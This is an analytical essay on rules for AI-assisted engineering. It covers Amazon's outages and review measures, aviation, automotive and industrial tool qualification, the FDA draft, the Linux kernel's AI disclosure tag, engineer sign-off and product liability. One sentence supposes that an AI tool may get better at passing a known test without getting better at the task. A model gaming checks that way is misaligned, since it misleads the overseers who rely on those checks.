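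Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the US FDA sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The FDA cited an old rule that requires the quality unit to approve specifications, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

### What happened at Amazon

Amazon's shopping site failed several times in early March 2026. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* relays reports that an outage on 2 March lost Amazon about 120,000 orders and another on 5 March lost it 6.3 million. The Financial Times then reported, from internal briefings and emails, that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, describes both the report and Amazon's denial. One briefing listed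 "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a run of incidents. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, it also mentioned new uses of generative AI whose safeguards were "not yet fully established", which supports the argument that AI designs need extra checks because their record is short.

Amazon disputed most of this in a public statement. It called the reports of a new approval requirement false and said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's cloud division had already publicly rebutted a Financial Times story in February that blamed AI coding tools for at least two cloud outages, GeekWire reported.

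Amazon's denial is specific, and the company knows its own approval rules, but it also had reasons to play down the role of AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the March meeting, and that someone had deleted the reference to generative AI from the later one. The deletion could have been a cover-up or a correction. Amazon's statement also oddly calls the cause of the one incident "unrelated to AI" while tracing it to an AI tool's bad advice.

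Even on Amazon's account, the incident is a problem for rules that depend on AI authorship. A person made the change based on wrong advice from AI, so a rule about AI-written code would not have covered it. The broader wording that the Financial Times reported, "AI-assisted", might have covered it, but only if the engineer counted reading a tool's advice as assistance.

Under the other measure that the press reported from internal documents, engineers who changed any of about 335 critical retail systems, such as ordering and payments, were to get additional approvals, document the change and pass automated reliability checks for 90 days. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction". The measure applied to a system because of the damage a fault there could do, and it covered code written entirely by hand. This is consistent with the same-test view.

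Since then Amazon has talked more about results than about tools. Also in March, Marc Brooker, a senior engineer in its cloud division, argued on the podcast SE Radio (2026) for writing explicit specifications and using them to generate both code and automated tests, so that teams depend less on reading code line by line. In October, Terkowitz (2026) told Amazon's engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that the company would define their role by outcomes for customers, and warned that any definition of good AI practice would probably look outdated within a year. The memo is about how Amazon judges its engineers, so it doesn't establish who had to approve what in March.

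### How such rules wear out

A rule that adds checks when people admit using AI gives them a reason not to admit it, and the extra checks will then apply to the careful contributors who still declare their AI patches. Incentives can also lead people to inflate their AI use. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an unofficial leaderboard that ranked Amazon employees by their AI use until the company removed it in May. Some employees had reportedly been running agents on meaningless tasks to raise their rank.

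A ban gives contributors more reason to hide their use of AI than a second review does, because disclosing it means losing the whole patch instead of some time. Gentoo may accept that risk, since even an imperfectly enforced ban makes the project's wishes clear to contributors and gives the project grounds to remove code later.

Fixed rules also become outdated. If a new version of the protein model raised the share of good designs from 1% to 20%, its proteins would need the second test no more than the biochemists' do, but a rule that applied to anything labelled "AI" would still require it. Even if regulators keep to their timetable, they will publish the final Annex 22 about 18 months after the draft, which is long enough for the tools to change a great deal. An outdated rule can also be too lax, because a tool that gets better at passing a known test without getting better at the task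 needs more checking than before.

Gentoo's council allowed for a new decision if someone makes the case for a tool without the problems it listed. Amazon's reset had an end date. A team could go further and give an agent's patches a second review until reviewers find serious faults in them no more often than in people's patches, starting again whenever the supplier changes the model. The team would need to know how often its own people make mistakes. Annex 22 similarly requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, but Drapeau observes that most organisations have never measured that process's error rate.

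## The case for approving the tool instead of each design

In August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord during a test, a loss of about $700 million. Its engineers had calculated the stresses with a widely used program, but they modelled one critical joint too coarsely, and the results understated the shear stress there by almost half. The program had a long, good record and was a reasonable tool for most of the structure. The engineers' mistake was to rely on it for that joint, with so coarse a model and no check that would have caught the error.

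Supporters of tool approval want to treat AI design tools the way safety-critical industries already treat other design software. Someone must show that a tool is good enough for a task before engineers rely on its output without checking it, but the tool needs no approval if they check the output fully. In the formula for escaped defects, a tool that produces designs affects the defect rate d, and a tool that checks designs affects the catch rate c. Approving a tool means accepting evidence about d or c in advance, so that engineers can skip a check they would otherwise repeat for every design.

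### Aviation

Companies that write software for airliners usually follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts it as one way to meet its rules (*AMC 20-115D*, 2017), and companies may propose another that is equally safe. A company first assigns each piece of software a level based on the harm a failure could do. At level A a failure could destroy the aircraft, while at level D it would only add slightly to the crew's workload. The company must then meet a list of objectives, which is longest for level A.

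A companion standard, DO-330, covers tools, and engineers call the approval of a tool its qualification. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a users' group of the two bodies, explains that a company must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to skip, shorten or automate a step that the standard requires and does not verify the output. A compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, could easily introduce a dangerous error, but companies normally leave it unqualified because they test the compiled program anyway. A generator that turns engineers' diagrams into level A source code needs the highest qualification if nobody reviews that code against the diagrams.

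The tool qualification level (TQL) runs from 1, the most demanding, to 5:

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the flight software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and the company drops other checks as a result | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software, and replaces only that check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

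Qualifying a tool takes far more work at TQL-1 than at TQL-5. A TQL-1 tool has to meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool 14, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, which also says most tools are TQL-5. At TQL-5, the company treats the tool as a black box and needs no record of how its maker built it. According to Pothon's *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (2013), qualifying a code generator at TQL-1 takes about as much effort as developing flight software.

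The middle row of the table needs some explanation. DO-178C makes companies check software in several overlapping ways so that one check can catch what another missed. If a company uses a proof tool on its source code and then cancels some tests because the proof succeeded, a fault in the tool matters more because one of those layers is gone. Pothon describes how a company can gradually earn permission to cancel checks. It qualifies the tool at TQL-5, keeps running the other checks and records what they find. If they never find anything the tool missed, the company can use that record to argue for TQL-4 and drop those checks.

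LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes the standard's aim that a tool should give "confidence at least equivalent" to the processes it replaces. That is a demanding test, but it compares the tool with people, who also miss things.

### Cars and industrial plants

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, uses two ratings to decide whether a tool needs qualification. The company first rates the tool's impact, meaning whether a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one. If it could not, the tool needs no qualification. If it could, the company rates its confidence (high, medium or low) that later steps would prevent or detect the tool's errors. High confidence gives tool confidence level 1 (TCL1), which needs no qualification. Medium gives TCL2 and low gives TCL3.

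To qualify a TCL2 or TCL3 tool, a company can use the tool's record in earlier projects, an assessment of how its maker developed it, tests of the tool itself, or proof that the maker followed a safety standard. ISO 26262 favours the last two for the most dangerous functions, such as braking, which it rates D (in aviation, A is the most serious). The main difference from aviation is that ISO 26262 grades detection, so a car maker gets some credit for catching most but not all of a tool's errors, whereas the aviation rule depends on whether the company has verified the output.

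IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as the one that shuts a valve in a chemical plant when a reactor overheats. It sorts the tools that developers use into three classes:

- T1 tools contribute nothing to the program that runs. A plain text editor is an example.
- T2 tools test or check the program. They can miss a fault but cannot create one.
- T3 tools produce something that ends up in the program, as a compiler does.

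For T2 and T3 tools, the developer needs documents that define how the tool behaves and an assessment of how much the project relies on it. For T3 tools, the developer also needs evidence that the tool behaves as documented, either from tests or from successful use in similar projects. Without that evidence, the developer must have other effective measures against failures the tool might cause. Each new version needs qualifying too, although evidence for the old version can count if the changes are small.

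The class depends on what the tool does, so thorough testing of the output doesn't move a T3 tool into a lower class. A text editor is T1, but it almost certainly becomes T3 when an AI assistant that writes whole functions is switched on.

### The FDA's draft for drugs

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI models whose output supports decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It recommends seven steps, and its main concepts come from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices.

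The company first states the question the model will help answer (step 1), then the model's context of use, including what other evidence will bear on the question (step 2). In one of the FDA's two invented examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so all patients in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to predict which patients are at low risk and can go home.

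In step 3 the company rates the model's risk from model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the result of a wrong decision would be, taking account of how likely it is. The FDA wants companies to judge the consequence as if the model did not exist. In the hospital example, influence is high because the model alone decides who goes home, and consequence is high because a mistake could kill someone, so the model's risk is high.

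The other example is a camera system that checks whether every vial of an injectable drug contains the right amount. A wrong amount could lead to dosing errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch by another method before release. That lowers the model's influence, and the FDA rates the risk as medium.

In step 4 the company plans how to show that the model is credible enough for this risk. The plan describes the model, its data, its training and how the company will test the trained model. The agency may want very little of this for a low-risk model, and all of it and more for a high-risk one. The company then carries out the plan (step 5) and documents the results, including any departures from the plan (step 6). In step 7 it decides whether the model is adequate. If it isn't, the company can test the model more rigorously, add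 controls, change the model or abandon the proposed use. It can also bring in other evidence so that less depends on the model, as aviation companies can by verifying a tool's output.

The draft does not cover AI in drug discovery. pharmaphorum's *Regulating the invisible hand* attributes this to discovery coming well before any regulatory decision, and the European Medicines Agency sees little regulatory risk in most discovery uses. The exclusion makes sense on the tool-approval view, because the company will test the molecule in animals and people, so nobody has to rely on the model that proposed it. A company that offered a model's toxicity prediction in place of some of those animal studies would be relying on the model, and the draft lists that as a covered use.

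The US health department's repository listed the FDA guidance as a draft in July 2026, and no final version has appeared as of December. Also in July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had both left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, told Bilodeau it was unclear who was now leading the agency's AI work. In November, FDA (2026) said its priorities still included a regulatory framework for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI under an executive order. Even a final version would contain only recommendations, and companies could use other approaches.

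### The same code, checked and unchecked

Suppose an engineer asks a language model to write code that opens a valve when a sensor reading crosses a limit. Aircraft cabins, anti-lock brakes and chemical reactors all need similar code.

In the first version of the case, the company verifies the code as if a new employee had written it. One group of engineers writes the requirements, another writes tests from them without looking at the model's code, and reviewers compare the code with the requirements line by line. For level A aircraft software, the tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but as few as 11 well-chosen tests can meet this rule. "Full" verification therefore means doing every check the standard lists, which involves far fewer tests than trying every input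 would take.

In the second version, the engineer reads the code, thinks it looks right, runs it a few times and installs it.

| Rules | Company fully verifies the code | Company relies on the code |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, level A | No qualification | TQL-1 |
| Cars | TCL1, no qualification | TCL3, strongest evidence needed |
| Industrial systems | T3, but checks can help to control the tool's errors | T3, with evidence that the tool meets its specification |
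| FDA's risk rating, by analogy | Medium | High |

An aviation company that verifies everything a tool produces doesn't have to qualify the tool. The FDA draft doesn't cover control code, but under its approach the company would still have to give the agency some account of the model, because a high-consequence decision is rated medium risk even when the model has little influence on it.

In the second version, the company would in practice have to verify the code or stop using the model. TQL-1 calls for detailed requirements for the tool, a documented design, and tests that cover its workings. Nobody knows how to write any of these for a model made of billions of learned numbers. Even TQL-4, the least demanding level for a tool that writes flight code, requires a description of everything the tool does.

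### Why a general model is hard to approve

Conventional code generators do pass TQL-1, but they rely on fixed rules that a language model lacks. Pothon explains that a generator's requirements contain every rule for turning a diagram into code, and that its developers check both the rules and the program that applies them. An appendix to DO-330 describes how a company can save further work by testing the generator once on representative diagrams and counting those tests towards every later program. This works because a given block in a diagram always becomes the same lines of code.

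A language model has no list of rules, and its input is ordinary language. "Open the valve if the pressure is too high" might mean to open it after one high reading or after ten in a row. The engineer may not have decided which, so there may be no correct translation to test against.

The model may also give different outputs for the same request. DO-178B, the 1992 aviation standard, allowed only deterministic tools to qualify, meaning tools that always give the same output for the same input in the same environment. The draft Annex 22 for drug factories has much the same condition for critical tasks. Users can often reduce the variation by adjusting the model's settings, but changing one word of a request may still produce a different program.

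Variation in a model's output doesn't by itself rule out approving the model, since a company can estimate its fault rate from a set of checked programs, as a team can from a colleague's past patches. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the company would have to properly check about 3,000 programs from the task at hand and find no faults.

Frequent changes to a tool then make its qualification go out of date. Under EASA's guidance, companies should analyse the impact when a qualified tool changes and verify or qualify it again as needed. Suppose, using invented figures, that qualifying a model costs $3 million and saves $5,000 of checking per program. The company breaks even after 600 programs. If the supplier replaces the model every three months and the company writes 100 programs in that time, each version saves only $500,000, and approval pays only if requalifying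 costs less than that. The company could avoid this problem by running a fixed copy of an open-weight model on its own computers, but the tool would become outdated.

Supporters of the tool-approval view can accept all of this. They hold that a company can still use a tool that nobody can qualify if it fully verifies the tool's output. DO-178C doesn't require companies to qualify their programmers either, although programmers change jobs, vary from day to day and have no specification. Companies verify what their programmers write, and they can use a language model on the same terms.

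The reply is good, but it greatly weakens the case for approving the tool. If every AI-written program needs full verification, approving the tool adds nothing, and the result is the same as testing every design the same way. The two views differ only when someone wants to skip a check because the tool is good, which is also when AI would save the most work. The reply also works only if companies do the full verification and don't slide into skimming, which depends on whether reviewers can keep up.

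A middle way is to approve the checker but not the generator. A checking tool usually needs only TQL-5, and DO-330's appendix discusses using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. According to Pothon, the company has to consider whether the checker covers everything that needs checking, and whether a single error could affect both tools. Separate teams, separate development and different technical approaches help prevent shared errors. A checker that confirms that code follows the coding standard doesn't show whether the valve opens at the right pressure. Having one model write both the code and its tests is a poor arrangement because a misread requirement will probably lead to the same mistake in both.

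In principle, a language model that only reviews code is easier to qualify than one that writes it. It could come under TQL-5, so the company using it wouldn't need to know how it was built, but would have to specify which faults it finds and show that it finds them. If the company then dropped other checks on level A or B software because of it, the requirement would rise to TQL-4.

### What aviation regulators have proposed

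In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explicitly applies the reliance rule to AI. It argues that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA also warns that people may trust AI too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. Both points matter when judging whether a company's verification is as full as it claims.

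Most of EASA's other proposals concern AI inside aviation systems, such as software that helps a pilot or an air traffic controller, and concern the tools engineers use to design those systems only indirectly. In November 2025 the agency published a Notice of Proposed Amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers AI that assists people or acts under their oversight, and leaves generative AI for a later stage. The agency hopes to extend it to further areas of aviation eventually. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the consultation ran for three months and is the first step in a longer rulemaking task.

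In June 2026 EASA followed with a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, which is guidance, not law. EASA (2026) says the proposal extends the framework to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with no human present. The agency took comments until 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, reports that the paper also covers large language models, under strict limits on how critical their task may be.

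EASA's approach partly answers the complaint about missing specifications. It accepts that engineers can't trace a learned model's behaviour back to written requirements. Developers would instead declare the conditions the model can handle, show that their data represent those conditions, and keep the model within them. A company might be able to do this for a model that writes one narrow type of valve code, but it would be much harder for a general coding agent, whose users can ask it for anything.

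The agency's work for 2024 to 2027 includes a separate strand on approving AI tools, listed as "Trustworthy AI tools" in slides by its representative in Southeast Asia (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). Standards bodies are also working on AI. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a joint EUROCAE and SAE standard for AI in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, planned for publication at the end of 2026, and a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Until some of this is final, a company that wants to use a language model on flight software has to treat it under DO-330 like any other tool, which in practice means verifying everything the model writes.

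## The case for a responsible person and a record of origin

A company that can't qualify a language model can still let its engineers use one if somebody checks the output and takes responsibility for it. Supporters of the responsible-person view would make that the general rule and add a record of each design's origin so that others can trace a fault later.

A record of origin matters because people sometimes have to rely on a product's history when they cannot test the product itself. In 2023 airlines learned that AOG Technics, a small London dealer, had sold jet engine parts with forged certificates. Many of the parts may have been sound, but nobody could show which ones, so mechanics had to find the parts in more than a hundred engines.

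### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most servers and all Android phones. Its developers adopted a rule requiring both a responsible person and a record of AI use, but stopped requiring the record within a year.

Every Linux kernel patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still decides what goes into it, introduced the line in 2004, after the company SCO had claimed that programmers had copied its Unix code into Linux. By adding the line, contributors certify, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it. Each maintainer (a developer in charge of one part of the kernel) who passes the patch on adds another line.

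The argument over AI began in July 2025 with a proposal to tag patches that AI tools had helped to write. One person replied on the Linux kernel mailing list that such details belonged in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, and not in the project's permanent history. The argument grew more heated over a patch that Sasha Levin, a maintainer at Nvidia, had submitted under his own name although a language model had written all of it, including the description. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code*, the code worked but made the kernel slower, and its reviewers and testers had missed the slowdown. Torvalds conceded that nobody had reviewed the patch properly, partly because it had no label.

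At their annual summit that December, leading maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools, according to It's FOSS. Levin then wrote the policy (Levin, 2025, *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*).

Some developers wanted tougher wording against "AI slop", meaning careless machine output that wastes reviewers' time. In January 2026 Torvalds called the argument over bans "pointless posturing". He reasoned that people who send slop don't label it, so no documentation would stop them, and that the rules should treat AI as just another tool.

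The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, which shipped with kernel 7.0, bars AI agents from adding a sign-off, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person submitting the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence and take full responsibility for it. The patch should also have an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and model version. On the mailing list, developers discussed a further instruction, which warned that leaving out the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work".

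### What the rule is now

The current kernel documentation still bans AI assistants from signing off, but it no longer requires them to add an Assisted-by tag. An intermediate version included both rules in its instructions for fixing bugs. The current version has no section on attribution.

In July 2026, before the tag disappeared, developers shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave software companies free advertising. Jonathan Corbet, who looks after the kernel's documentation, mentioned in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026) that at least one maintainer was stripping the tags out before accepting patches. He had counted 706 tagged commits in an early version of kernel 7.2, about 5% of the total, and he argued on the mailing list that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it.

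Linux kernel maintainers met again in Prague on 8 October 2026 and agreed to drop the requirement to tag AI-assisted patches. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changesets in the 7.3 cycle, about 10%, carried the tag. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors were using language models. Some had never read the rule, and others kept quiet for fear of a backlash. The maintainers may have given up early, since the share of tagged patches had doubled within one release, but nobody knows whether contributors had become more honest or were using more AI.

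Levin posted the patch to remove the requirement the next day. On 16 October, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) cautioned that the patch was still a proposal. The documentation has since changed.

Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, and those in Prague suggested explaining this in the cover letter, where the debate had started 15 months earlier. According to Linuxiac, the proposal also left the kernel's separate document on tool-generated content unchanged. In *Provide guidelines for tool-generated content*, Hansen summed up that document's aim as asking contributors to show their work and make it easy to review.

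When the developer Laurent Pinchart argued that the project still needed to set expectations about AI, Torvalds sarcastically told him to give up compilers and write his patches in assembler. Torvalds thinks the important question is whether contributors understand what they submit. His comparison is only partly fair, because a language model doesn't follow fixed rules as a compiler does, and a programmer who understands a request to it may know very little about the code it returns. Torvalds could reply that this is why the programmer has to read the code.

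### Two uses for a record

A record of origin can help a reviewer before a patch goes in and an investigator years later. The kernel's developers mostly debated its use in review. Several maintainers wrote on the mailing list that they used the information to decide how to review a patch and how urgently. A sentence in the cover letter gives reviewers that information at least as well as a tag.

The investigator loses more. *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on the blog LPAR, complains that when terrible defects turn up, nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI-generated code introduced them. A patient person can still look up a cover letter in the mailing list's public archive, but searching thousands of them for unstandardised remarks is much slower than searching for a tag.

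How much the kernel gave up depends on how good its record was. If half of the changesets in the 7.3 cycle had AI help, the tag marked only about a fifth of those. An investigator would then have missed most of the AI-assisted code and might have taken the untagged code for human work. The shorter tag also omitted the model's name and version, the details that would help most if one model had put the same flaw into many patches. Tracing such a flaw requires a record that the tool makes automatically, and few contributors to a volunteer-friendly project would accept compulsory logging of their tools.

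LPAR also argues that nobody can enforce the kernel's licence, the GPL, in the United States if nobody knows which parts of the kernel AI generated. The GPL obliges anyone who distributes the kernel to share the source code, and it rests on copyright. US copyright law doesn't protect purely AI-generated material, and the Copyright Office expects applicants to disclose which parts of a work AI generated. LPAR's conclusion goes too far, because people wrote most of the kernel's code before these tools existed. The worry is more reasonable for new parts of the kernel that a model wrote almost entirely.

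Other projects have split the two uses differently. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, requires contributors to disclose AI help but does not let them credit an AI tool in the commit itself, according to a message on the kernel's mailing list.

Torvalds has since given an example of the rule in use. In October he posted ten patches to speed up the kernel when many processors read the same file. By his own account, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, while he ran the benchmarks. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations overlap in a particular order. Torvalds handed further work to a developer who had tackled the same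 problem before. The code had a serious fault even though the person responsible for it understood the kernel as well as anyone. Reviewers found the fault by reading the patches, and knowing how he had made them probably helped.

### Engineers who sign for other people's work

Civil engineers have worked under a stricter version of this view for a century. In the United States, state law generally requires a licensed engineer to sign and seal the drawings for a building or bridge. The engineer must have been in "responsible charge", which means directing the work, not just reviewing it at the end. Most states exempt companies that make products, so an engineer who designs a car bracket usually needs no licence.

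American engineering students learn about the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where two suspended walkways fell into the lobby in July 1981 and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one instead of from the roof, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm approved the fabricator's drawings without redoing the calculation. Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, argued that by custom the fabricator was responsible for those connections. Missouri took away both men's licences. An engineer who blames a language model for a bad detail would be making much the same argument as Gillum and Duncan.

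The National Society of Professional Engineers publishes ethics opinions, which are advice and not law. In Case 24-02, its review board considered an engineer who used AI to prepare a report and design drawings for a client. The engineer had a chatbot draft the report, then checked the content carefully and reworded it. The engineer relied on an AI drafting tool for the drawings and gave them only a cursory review. The client found dimensions that didn't line up and missing safety features that local regulations required.

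The board did not consider using AI unethical in itself, but it faulted the engineer for giving up responsible charge of the drawings and for putting the client's private information into an open AI tool. It also found no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it. Like the kernel's maintainers ten months into their own experiment, the board ended up with a strong rule requiring a responsible person and a weak one on keeping a record of origin.

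The same board considered a similar problem in an older opinion, Case 98-3. An engineer had bought a CD-ROM advertised as making the design of any construction project as easy as clicking a mouse, and then began offering design services in a field they knew nothing about. The board called that unethical because the engineer lacked competence in the field. Responsible charge requires the signer to have the relevant knowledge, whatever tool they use.

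### Software of unknown provenance

The main software standard for medical devices, IEC 62304, gives the record more weight. It has a category called "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, which includes ready-made software that nobody developed for use in a medical device, such as an ordinary operating system. The category also includes any earlier software whose developers left no adequate records of how they made it, no matter who they were.

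A manufacturer may use software of unknown provenance (SOUP) but must treat it as a possible source of harm. It must record the item's name, maker and exact version. If a failure could injure someone, it must also state what the item has to do and what hardware and software it needs. It must then go through the maker's published list of known bugs and check whether any could lead to a dangerous situation.

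AI-written code doesn't fit neatly into this category. Code that an agent writes for a particular insulin pump isn't ready-made, and the manufacturer can create the missing records by specifying, reviewing and testing the code under its own process. The code then has a known history even though a model wrote it. But if an engineer copies in a function that an agent wrote two years ago for another project, with no record of who checked it, the function looks very much like SOUP. Even the usual precautions would offer little protection, because the function has no version number and no maker who publishes its bugs.

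The standard therefore supports asking whether anyone can show how the code came about and who checked it. This is more useful than asking whether AI wrote it, and a company can answer it from its own files.

### Who pays

Kernel development runs on trust, as one developer put it on the mailing list. A contributor who deceives maintainers can expect them to demand more from later patches or reject them outright, but signing a patch puts no money at stake. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, relies on financial compensation instead.

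Under the directive, software counts as a product, whether it runs inside a device or over the internet. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer by proving the defect, the damage and the link between them, without proving that anyone was careless. It makes no difference to the injured person whether the manufacturer's staff or a coding agent wrote the faulty line.

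The directive also gives companies a reason to keep records. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer doesn't, the court will presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A company that can't trace where its code came from will find it harder to rebut either presumption.

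In most EU member states, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The older directive had the same defence, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the test was the knowledge available in the world, not what the manufacturer knew. So a company could not use this defence just by showing that none of its staff had read the code.

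The directive leaves large gaps. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not lost business, so an online shop that loses a day's orders gets no compensation under it. Volunteers who give away open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a phone maker that builds their code into its product is not. The phone maker is therefore liable for defects in code that a kernel contributor signed off on. Only individuals can claim, so a manufacturer that wants to recover money from the supplier of its coding agent must rely on the contract between them.

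### Can anyone tell what AI made?

The case for a record of origin assumes that "made by AI" has a clear meaning. During the kernel debate, one developer asked on the mailing list how much help should require the tag and listed several levels that the simple tag treated alike. A model might write the patch from a single request, or write it and have the contributor review it carefully. A person might fix a bug that a model found, or write the code and leave the tests to a model.

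One answer is to record what the tool did. Konstantin Ryabitsev, replying to Corbet's message, reported that it was easy to teach an agent to add notes such as "design, codegen, tests". These notes would help a reviewer see, for example, that a model wrote both the code and the tests, which makes passing the tests weaker evidence that the code is correct.

A label also becomes less informative as more code carries it. Claude writes over 90% of code contributions at Anthropic, so a tag for AI help would apply to nearly all of them. At the Prague meeting, Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead, and another developer said it would be useful for deciding whom to spend time helping. In November, Torvalds (2026) wrote in the announcement of *Linux 7.4-rc2* that AI tools had again driven many of the fixes and that "we can just take it for granted".

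If people won't say what they used, a reviewer might try to infer it from the code. Pan and colleagues (2024) tested five detectors using 5,069 programming problems with human solutions in Python. They had ChatGPT solve the same problems, using 13 variations of the request, and the detectors did poorly. Suh and colleagues (2025) also found that existing detectors performed badly, especially on kinds of code they had not been trained on. They trained better detectors, the best of which reached an F1 score of about 83 out of 100. F1 combines the share of AI-written code a detector finds with the share of the code it flags that is AI-written.

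Suppose a detector catches 85% of AI-written patches and wrongly flags 15% of human ones. If 500 of 1,000 patches are AI-written, it flags 425 of them and 75 human patches, so 15% of the flagged patches are human-written. If 900 are AI-written, it flags 765 of them and only 15 human patches, but most of the patches it clears are AI-written too (135 of 220). Newer detectors may do better, though the models they have to recognise keep changing, and when a contributor edits the output, it is less clear whether the patch counts as AI-written.

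A detector's result can't justify rejecting one person's patch with error rates like these, particularly in a project where the main punishment is a reputation for dishonesty.

### What a label does to the reviewer

Contributors who hid their use of AI had some reason to. In a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, Acar and colleagues described an experiment in which 1,026 engineers evaluated the same Python code, with some told that its author had used AI and others that the author had not. Those who believed that AI had helped rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, although they rated the code about the same. The penalty was 13% for women and 6% for men. In this experiment, the label changed how engineers judged the author but not how they judged the design, which is what a record of origin is meant to help them assess.

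Other experiments found that labels do change how people judge the work. Huang and colleagues (2020) had 37 programmers review code changes inside a brain scanner, with labels attributing the changes to men, women or a machine. The apparent author affected the reviews even after the researchers controlled for the quality of the code. In two studies with 2,280 people, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) presented identical medical advice as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor using AI. Participants found the advice less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI was involved, even alongside a doctor. The participants were members of the public, and trained reviewers may react differently.

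None of the three experiments shows whether a label helps reviewers find more faults, which is what a team most needs to know. Lower ratings could come from closer reading or from prejudice. Researchers could find out by planting known faults in a set of patches, labelling the same patches "human" for half of the reviewers and "AI" for the other half, and counting the faults each group catches. Until then, the best evidence that a label would help is Torvalds's remark about Levin's patch, which is one man's explanation after the fact.

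### When the signer can't follow the work

Naming a responsible person does little good if that person doesn't understand what they are signing. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law article about AI products, argues that companies use the "human in the loop" as a liability shield. The person is supposed to catch the system's mistakes but usually doesn't know how it can fail, and so can't intervene knowledgeably. When it fails, the blame falls on that person instead of whoever built the unsafe system. Tschider wants the law to shift liability to the people outside the loop, who design and test the AI.

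Tschider writes about people who supervise an AI system's decisions, often customers whose contracts force the role on them. A programmer who chooses to use an agent and can discard what it writes is in a stronger position. But the objection applies again when an employer sets a quota that nobody could meet while reading the code, because the programmer's signature then serves mainly to identify whom to blame.

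The case for a responsible person requires at least one signer who has gone through the design closely enough to defend it, which takes up some of the time the tool saved. A common reply is that people have always signed for more than they could personally check. The chief engineer of an aircraft, for example, doesn't understand every part, but relies on a chain of signatures that starts with someone who worked out the part and can explain it. If an agent designed the part and everyone in the chain only skimmed it, no signer has worked it out or can explain it.

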